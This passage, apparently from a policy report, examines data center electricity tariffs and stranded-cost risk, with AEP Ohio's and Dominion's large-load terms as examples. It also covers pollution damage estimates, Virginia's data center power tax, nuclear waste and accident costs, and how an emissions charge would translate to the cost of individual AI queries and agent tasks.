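The other risk is that a utility builds equipment for a data center that its owner then cancels, shrinks or closes. The unpaid part of the equipment's cost is called a stranded cost, and without special terms the utility will usually try to recover it from its remaining customers. Large-load tariffs, which set rates and contract terms for very large customers, are meant to prevent this.

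In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered AEP Ohio to write such a tariff for data centers, adopting a settlement among the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025). In November Virginia's regulator created a rate class called GS-5 for Dominion's largest customers, effective January 2027. Both apply to new customers of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio operates in a market state and mainly needs to recover the cost of wires, while Dominion also owns power plants.

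Customers have to keep paying for the length of their contracts. Dominion's new customers must generally sign for at least 14 years, according to Citizen Portal. AEP Ohio's commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four while the site is still growing.

The minimum bill sets the least the customer pays in that time, however little power it uses. In Virginia, the customer owes at least 85 percent of the charges for its contracted transmission and distribution capacity and 60 percent of those for generation, WYDaily (2025) reported. AEP Ohio's minimum is also 85 percent. The generation minimum is presumably lower because a utility can sell a power plant's output to someone else, while a substation beside an empty building may have no other use.

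Collateral protects the utility if the customer can't pay. Under Virginia's rules, a company without strong enough credit may have to provide collateral for up to 60 percent of its minimum charges for all 14 years. But a company that qualifies without collateral in 2027 could be much weaker financially by 2035. Data center developers also often borrow heavily and create a separate company for each site, and that company's promise to pay is worth little unless its parent or a bank guarantees it. AEP Ohio requires customers to prove they can meet their obligations.

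An exit fee applies when a customer leaves before its contract ends. AEP Ohio charges one if a project is canceled or can't meet its commitments. A customer that needs less power than it expected can also ask the utility to try to assign up to 25 percent of its contract to another customer, according to the law firm Vorys. The new customer then pays for equipment that would otherwise sit idle.

A separate customer class matters because a commission sets rates by adding up the cost of serving each class. If data centers share a class with factories, the factories can end up paying for plants and lines that the data centers made necessary. Virginia's new class makes it possible to separate these costs, but the commission has not yet done so for power plants. Instead, it asked Dominion to propose a method in its 2027 rate case. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion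 Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticized the delay. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) welcomed the class for its "much stronger financial requirements."

Neither tariff covers every data center. AEP Ohio exempts those it already served or had under contract, although a pending rate case could change that, according to its *Data Center Tariff*.

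### How AEP Ohio's queue shrank

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had so many requests for power that it stopped accepting new ones. Fifty customers wanted 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Once the tariff took effect, developers had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of roughly $10,000 to $100,000.

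Requests for 13,023 MW at 36 sites remained after that step. By February 2026, developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, all for data centers due to open by 2030, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks*. That is 19 percent of the original 30 GW and 43 percent of the power formally requested.

More than half of the original demand disappeared when developers had to pay a fee that is tiny compared with the cost of a data center. Many of those requests were probably placeholders, perhaps for projects that the same developers were also proposing elsewhere. The further drop from 13 GW to 5.6 GW is better evidence of how the contract terms affected demand, since those developers had paid for a study and then declined to sign. AEP Ohio credits the tariff for the smaller queue, but some of the projects may have moved to another utility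 or to their own gas turbines, so companies didn't necessarily abandon 24 GW of data centers.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for the same grid, disputes how much has changed. It told Evans (2026), in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, that the 30 GW was never a planning forecast and that AEP had not reduced its actual forecast. AEP (2025) told PJM in September that it was counting 85 percent of the 13 GW, or 11.1 GW, with demand growing from 2031. Counting 85 percent of the signed contracts gives about 4.8 GW. If AEP still uses the higher figure, signed contracts cover less than half of it, and planners could approve lines for data centers that nobody has promised to build.

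### A $500 million upgrade

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for a 1,200 MW data center and finances the work at 8 percent. The data center signs a 14-year contract with a minimum bill set at 85 percent of that capacity. At the illustrative transmission price used earlier, $60,000 per megawatt a year, it owes at least $61 million annually. The owner closes the data center after five years. Because the early payments went mostly to interest, $376 million of the upgrade's cost is still unpaid.

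| Data center and exit terms | Minimum bill per year | Still unpaid after five years | Owner pays on leaving | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 MW, owes the minimum bill for the other nine years | $61 million | $376 million | $382 million | nothing |
| 1,200 MW, owes a fee of three years' minimum bills | $61 million | $376 million | $184 million | $192 million |
| 600 MW, owes the minimum bill for the other nine years | $31 million | $555 million | $191 million | $364 million |

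The first contract covers the upgrade. The nine remaining bills add up to $551 million, but a single payment at exit is worth more than the same money spread over nine years, so $382 million settles them. In the second row, the exit fee covers fewer years and leaves other customers with half the debt. The third data center needs the same equipment but is half the size, and its minimum bill doesn't cover the interest, so the debt grows every year. The data center would fail to cover the upgrade even if it stayed for all 14 years. A utility can catch this beforehand by comparing the minimum bills with the cost of the particular upgrade, and can ask for a larger payment at the start if they fall short.

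The first row also assumes that the owner can pay. If the owner went bankrupt, the utility would depend on the collateral the owner had posted. Virginia's rules allow up to about $514 million of collateral in this example, which would cover the loss. Without collateral, other customers would pay the whole $376 million.

Real contracts would probably do somewhat worse than these, because part of each minimum bill pays for lines that already existed. They could also do better if another data center took over the site within a year, since most of the loss would then disappear. A takeover that quick is likely when one company fails but unlikely when demand for AI computing falls everywhere, which is when the most owners would want to leave.

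### Too strict or too short

Data center companies object that strict terms overcharge them. A site that contracts for 1,000 MW and draws 700 MW pays for 850 MW. At $60,000 per megawatt, that is $9 million a year more than it would pay for the 700 MW it uses. If the utility had room on its lines and built very little, the minimum bill could exceed the cost of serving the site. AEP Ohio's tariff also applies to data centers but not to a steel mill with the same demand, whereas Virginia's rate class depends on how much power a customer uses.

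The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because the company chooses how much power to contract for and the utility has to build for that amount. The minimum bills are also small for a company that intends to operate its site. For a 1,000 MW site, the minimum of $51 million a year is less than 1 percent of the roughly $9 billion a year it costs to own and run the site. The bills are a serious burden mainly for developers who have land and a plan but no tenant, and they are largely meant to discourage such developers.

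Consumer advocates have the opposite objection, that the contracts end before customers have paid for the equipment. Utilities commonly spread the cost of a power line over about 40 years. If they spread $500 million evenly over that time, $325 million is still unpaid when a 14-year contract ends. Power plants are a bigger problem because Virginia's minimum payment for generation is lower than its minimum for power lines. A data center that paid only the 60 percent minimum for 14 years would cover about a fifth of the construction cost of a plant built for it. A reactor can run for 60 years or more.

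The obvious remedy is to make data centers pay off their equipment within the contract, as the first data center in the example does. Paying for the $500 million upgrade over 14 years takes about $61 million a year, compared with $42 million a year over 40 years. This would satisfy advocates, but it would strengthen the companies' complaint, because after year 14 the utility's other customers could use a line that the data center had already paid for.

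## How the costs could reach the people who use AI

A data center's owner could pay for every line and power plant built for it and still leave other people worse off. The data center's demand can raise the market price of electricity for everyone, and the plants that supply it can harm people who never use AI. Economists treat these two effects differently, which matters when deciding what costs a government should add to the price of AI.

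### Higher prices and unpriced harm

When new demand raises a market price, sellers gain what buyers lose. In the earlier example of a capacity auction, 2,525 MW of new data centers made other customers pay about $7 billion more a year for the same power plants, and the plants' owners received the money. Economists call this payment a transfer because it used up no extra fuel, steel or labor. They generally oppose taxing it, because a high price encourages investors to build plants and customers to save power.

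A tax on the transfer could also cost those data centers much more than paying for new plants. Charging them the full $7 billion would come to about $7,600 per megawatt-day, more than seven times the $1,000 assumed earlier for new capacity.

Pollution is different because nobody receives what the victims lose. Soot from a gas plant can shorten lives downwind, and carbon emissions harm people, many of whom are not born yet. Outage risk belongs in the same category, since a blackout caused by a shortage also hits customers whose demand never grew. Some water use does too, because utilities keep water cheap so that everyone can afford it, which makes its price a poor measure of scarcity (Faivre and Cen 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*).

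Faivre and Cen also count higher electricity bills as an externality. They cite AEP Ohio's announcement that household bills would rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centers. They are right about cost shifts, which can make a site that is expensive to serve look cheap to a data center's owner. But an increase from PJM's auction is a change in the market price, which data centers also pay.

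This distinction makes little difference to a household, which loses the same money either way. The gain from higher prices goes to power companies' shareholders, who are mostly other people, so a government can reasonably decide to compensate the household even if the market is working properly. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because new supply brings down a high price, while pollution calls for a charge or a limit on the pollution itself.

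### What the pollution costs

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) gives the most direct estimate. Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, multiplied the power use of about 2,800 US data centers in 2025 by the average emissions of power plants in each region. Muller then used a model to estimate how the pollution spreads and how many early deaths it causes, valuing each death at about $10 million and each ton of carbon dioxide at $190, a figure the US government adopted under President Biden.

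The damage totaled $24.6 billion for 2025, or about $100 per MWh, of which carbon accounts for roughly $80. In six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per MWh exceeded the average price that businesses paid for the electricity. It was $152 per MWh in Iowa and $66 in Oregon, because Iowa's region burns more coal and gas.

These figures depend heavily on the value placed on carbon emissions. At $50 a ton, an earlier official figure, the total falls to $9.9 billion, or about $40 per MWh. If fine particles are deadlier than Muller's main case assumes, the total rises to $30.7 billion, or about $120 per MWh. The data also include cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damage.

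The estimate uses a region's average emissions, which is a weakness because new demand often makes particular plants run harder. Its carbon part implies about 0.42 tons per MWh, close to what an efficient gas plant emits, so the national figure would change little if gas plants met the new demand. The estimate would be too low where coal plants met the demand, and too high for a data center that caused a reactor to reopen.

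Averages also miss the worst local cases. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that these turbines created an air pollution hotspot that crossed a state line. EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks* points out that off-grid turbines run day and night, while emergency diesel generators run only for tests and outages.

### A charge equal to the harm

In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could make people take account of harm they do to others. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm done by one more unit of an activity. Suppose a megawatt-hour (MWh) of gas power costs $50 to produce and emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide, which does $76 of harm at $190 a ton. Without a charge, a company will run a computing job worth $100 per MWh, although the power costs society $126. With a $76 charge, it would drop that job but still run one worth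 $200 per MWh.

Nobody charges US data centers this way. Several arrangements come closer for particular costs.

Cost-based rates make a data center pay for the equipment it needs. In August 2026, Virginia began making data centers pay for their own power lines, which could save other customers hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TechRadar's *Virginia just forced data centers to pay their own way*. Such rates address the shifting of costs to other customers, but not pollution.

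Prices that vary by hour reflect how strained the grid is. PJM's wholesale energy price already works this way, so a data center that buys at that price saves more by cutting its use on a hot afternoon than at night. A nuclear contract can preserve this incentive if it is a contract for differences on a reactor's output, because the payments do not depend on how much power the data center uses. The data center still saves the market price of each megawatt-hour it does not use. But hourly prices include little of the harm from pollution, so power can be cheap on a windless night even when much of it comes from polluting plants.

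In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create a non-firm, or interruptible, service. A data center that takes it will pay less but lose power before its neighbors do, so its owner will bear outage risk that the neighbors would otherwise share.

A carbon price comes closest to Pigou's idea because the charge rises and falls with emissions. The nearest recent proposal for data centers is a California Senate bill, reported in Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026), that would raise taxes on the natural gas they use to make electricity. The increase would not apply to gas that utilities burn in their power plants to supply data centers.

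Virginia's Senate proposed a fee on data centers' diesel generators in June 2026. It would have charged $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on size and emission standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). This would have rewarded cleaner generators, but because the fee was based on capacity, an owner would have owed the same whether a generator ran for ten hours or a thousand.

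### Taxes on electricity and computing

Virginia's legislature instead chose to tax the electricity that data centers use. It is the first statewide tax in the country aimed specifically at their consumption, according to Taylor (2026) in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour ($11 per MWh), according to the Virginia journalist Brandon Jarvis. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to data centers in proportion to their use. If it collected $650 million, a data center with 1 percent of the consumption would get back $500,000, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*.

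The tax is a small and poorly targeted charge for harm. It is about an eighth of Muller's estimate of $92 per MWh for Virginia, and a data center with its own gas turbines gets no discount for switching to a reactor. The average rate also falls as the industry grows, because the state refunds revenue above a limit, which it reaches at about 55 TWh a year. Muller estimates that Virginia's data centers used 46 TWh in 2025 and that planned ones would use another 75 TWh. If all the planned ones open, refunds will cut the average rate to about $5 per MWh.

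The tax raises money, although the revenue has been slow to arrive, according to Scott (2026) in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. The money helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give the state a stake in having more data centers. The $600 million limit on this revenue weakens that concern, because data centers built after the state reaches it will not add to the total.

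Two Oregon Democrats in Congress have made similar proposals. Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill in 2026 to tax data centers larger than 1 MW at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Her office expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for five federal programs, Techstrong IT reports. Senator Ron Wyden proposed a low single-digit excise tax in August and wants to end federal tax breaks for building data centers (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*).

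Others would tax the computing. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses a charge on the number of calculations each company performs, and a "token tax" on the AI output companies sell. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Faivre and Cen object that a token tax would miss the training of new models, which happens before anyone buys a token. A tax on rented computing would cover training, but a company could avoid it by building its own data center.

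Tokens are also a poor measure of energy. According to estimates collected in *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), writing a million tokens takes about 50 times as much electricity as rereading a million tokens that the system has already processed and stored. A flat tax per token would charge the same for both, whether the electricity came from coal or a reactor. An electricity tax is easier to collect because utilities already meter electricity use, but only a charge on emissions would give companies a direct reason to choose cleaner power.

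### Nuclear waste and accidents

Nuclear power emits no carbon in operation, but it has other costs that its price may not cover. One is the disposal of spent fuel, which the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the federal government to start removing from power plants by January 1998. For three decades, US law charged reactor owners $1 per MWh for disposal, and they passed the fee on to their customers.

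The government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the waste, then abandoned the project in 2010. State utility regulators and the nuclear industry sued, arguing that customers should not pay for a program that no longer existed. In November 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Energy Department to stop collecting the nuclear waste fee. The law requires the energy secretary to check whether the fee matches the cost of disposal, but without a plan there was no cost to check it against. The court found the secretary "unable to conduct a legally adequate fee assessment," according to ExchangeMonitor's *Court Orders DOE to Halt Nuclear Waste Fee Collection* (2014).

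The Department of Energy stopped collecting its nuclear waste fee, which raised about $750 million a year, on May 16, 2014, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Suspends $750M Annual Nuclear Waste Fee*. The fee can return if the energy secretary complies with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 or Congress passes a different plan. Until then, a technology company that buys nuclear power pays nothing toward disposing of the waste created in generating it.

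The old fees remain in the Nuclear Waste Fund, which held $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025 and earned about $1.9 billion that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Taxpayers are paying for the government's failure to collect the fuel. Reactor owners sued to recover the cost of storing it, and the Treasury has paid them $12.2 billion so far, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). The department thinks it could owe up to $44 billion more. The $1.1 billion paid in fiscal 2025 was more than the fee used to raise in a year.

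The other cost comes from accidents. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, but it limits how much they owe. Nearly $16 billion would be available for an accident at an operating plant, according to *ISFSI liability protection gap* (2026), a post on a campaigners' blog about nuclear power. If the damage cost more than that, Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

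The value of that protection depends on how likely a severe accident is. If an accident would do $200 billion of harm and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at each reactor each year, the uncovered $184 billion averages about $1.8 million a year per reactor, or 23 cents per MWh. At 1 in 10,000, it averages $2.30 per MWh. Both figures are far below the $76 per MWh for carbon from an efficient gas plant, as was the waste fee. Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows these probabilities well and that people care about a disaster more than its average cost suggests. Still, charging for accident risk and waste would probably do little to close the cost gap between gas with a carbon charge and a reactor that is already running.

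### From the power plant to the user

Who ends up paying a charge depends partly on where in the supply chain it applies. If power plants had to pay $50 for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, an efficient gas plant's costs would rise by $20 per MWh. In the hours when gas plants set the market price, all electricity would cost $20 more per MWh. A one-gigawatt reactor would not pay the charge but would earn up to $160 million more a year.

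A technology company with a contract for differences would recover that increase from the reactor's owner, so its total cost for the electricity the contract covers would stay the same. Households without such a contract would pay the higher price, unless the government returned the money to them.

A tax on data center electricity avoids this. At $50 per MWh, a one-gigawatt site running all year would owe $438 million, about 5 percent of the roughly $9 billion a year it costs to own and run the site. If the operator rents the site to an AI company, who pays the tax at first depends on the lease. A tenant that pays for its own electricity would pay the tax immediately, while an operator that had promised a fixed rent would have to pay it until the lease ended. Once the AI company is paying the tax, it could accept lower profits, make its models more efficient or raise its prices.

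For an ordinary chatbot question that uses 0.3 watt-hours, the charge would be $0.000015. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in 2025, including cooling and idle machines, which would bring the charge to $0.000012.

Longer tasks use much more. Bahi compiled 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The table applies the $50 charge to some of them.

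| Use | Energy (watt-hours) | Charge at $50 per MWh | Uses before the charge reaches $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, measured by Google | 0.24 | $0.000012 | about 83,000 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (range 1.1–34) | $0.0002 | about 4,300 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | $0.0075 | about 130 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | $0.11 | about 9 |

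The agent figures are the least reliable because they come from two people's usage logs, and no company has published a measurement for its agents. At each step, an agent's model rereads the instructions, files and results it has accumulated, and the main uncertainty is how much energy this takes. The system stores the earlier processing, which saves most of the work, but the model still has to use it for every new word it generates.

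*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's Claude Code, a total of 752 tasks. About 95 percent of the tokens were rereads, roughly 260 for every token the model wrote. An estimate that includes the energy used for rereading put the total at about 250 kilowatt-hours, while a standard estimate that counts only output put it at about 10. Neither method has been checked against metered electricity use for tasks this long. At $50 per MWh, the charge for all ten weeks would be $12.50 by the higher estimate and 50 cents by the lower one.

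When many people use AI, these amounts matter to the grid long before they matter to any one user. Bahi calculates that a billion people each using 24 watt-hours a day for AI would draw an average of one gigawatt. The $438 million charge would then cost each of them 44 cents a year. If each person asked 20 short questions and gave an agent ten tasks every day, the draw would be 63 gigawatts and the charge about $28 a year each.

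### Whose behavior would change

Most users would probably not change how they use AI. People on free plans pay nothing per request, and subscribers pay the same whether they run ten agent tasks or none. Even businesses that pay by the token would see little difference. By one estimate in Bahi's database, generating a million output tokens uses about 2 kilowatt-hours, which would add a charge of 10 cents. If a business pays $15 for those tokens, its bill would rise by less than 1 percent.

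The AI company has more reason to respond, because it pays for all the requests. It also controls things that users rarely notice, such as how much old material an agent rereads. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task afresh would have cut their engineer's energy use by about 60 percent, although the agent would have lost some useful context.

The largest effects would come earlier, when a company chooses a site and a source of power. If the charge matched Muller's estimates, a one-gigawatt data center would owe about $750 million a year less in Oregon than in Iowa. That difference overstates the benefit of moving to Oregon, because the state's rivers will not produce more power for a new customer, and gas plants might have to replace the hydropower it used. A charge based on the plants that increase their output to meet the new demand would not reward the move.

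Whether gas or nuclear power is cheaper depends on the value placed on carbon emissions. A gas-powered one-gigawatt site emits 3.5 million tons a year. At $190 a ton, the annual charge would be about $670 million, more than the $263 million premium for nuclear power in the earlier example. At $50 a ton, it would be $175 million, and gas would still be cheaper. The two cost the same at $75 a ton.

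Even with the higher carbon charge, a company that could get gas turbines a year before a reactor would still choose the turbines, because leaving a finished site idle for a month costs about as much as paying the charge for a year. But the charge would give the company a reason to replace the turbines once cleaner power arrived, which the promise of a "gas bridge" does not.

Operating hours would change least, because a $50 charge costs a one-gigawatt site $50,000 an hour, while leaving its computers idle wastes about $900,000 an hour. If the charge varied with emissions from hour to hour, an operator might still move training to another site with spare chips and cleaner power. A flat tax like Virginia's gives operators no reason to do so.

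### Objections to charging data centers

Companies may build elsewhere to avoid a tax, and a state tax is the easiest to avoid. A data center that moved from Virginia to Ohio would avoid Virginia's tax, but Muller's estimate of damage per MWh is 40 percent higher in Ohio. The tax is probably too small to cause many such moves, since at $11 per MWh a one-gigawatt site would owe $96 million a year, about 1 percent of its costs. A larger charge would work better nationally, though companies could still go abroad. Wyden's proposal would also cover data centers in space, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Democrat proposes excise tax on data centers, including in space*.

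Another objection is that nobody can trace a given harm to a given data center, let alone to its AI work, because power from many plants mixes on the grid and the same building may run chatbots and store family photographs. This is a good argument against taxing AI as such, but a much weaker one against charging power plants for their emissions, which the owner can measure without knowing who used the electricity. Such a charge would also treat a data center and a steel mill alike. The value of the harm would remain uncertain, but a charge at the low end of Muller's range would be closer to the likely harm than the present price of zero in most states.

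The objection AI companies care about most is that prices also leave out benefits. A medical discovery made with AI may help millions of people who pay the AI company nothing. Muller makes a rough comparison, assuming that AI uses 15 percent of data centers' electricity and so causes $3.7 billion of the damage. If AI raised US output by 0.5 percent, the damage would be 2.4 percent of the gain. The 15 percent may already be out of date. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that servers designed for AI will use 31 percent of data centers' electricity worldwide in 2026. That share would roughly double the damage, but it would still be small compared with the gain.

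That comparison is a good reason not to ban AI data centers, but it doesn't show that they should pollute for free. AI companies and their customers already receive much of the gain, so only the part that reaches other people is missing from prices. A company can also produce the same discovery with cleaner electricity. If a government wants more AI because of its wider benefits, it can subsidize the research directly and still charge for the pollution. Virginia subsidizes the buildings and equipment instead. Its sales tax exemption for data centers was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the most its new electricity tax can raise in a year.
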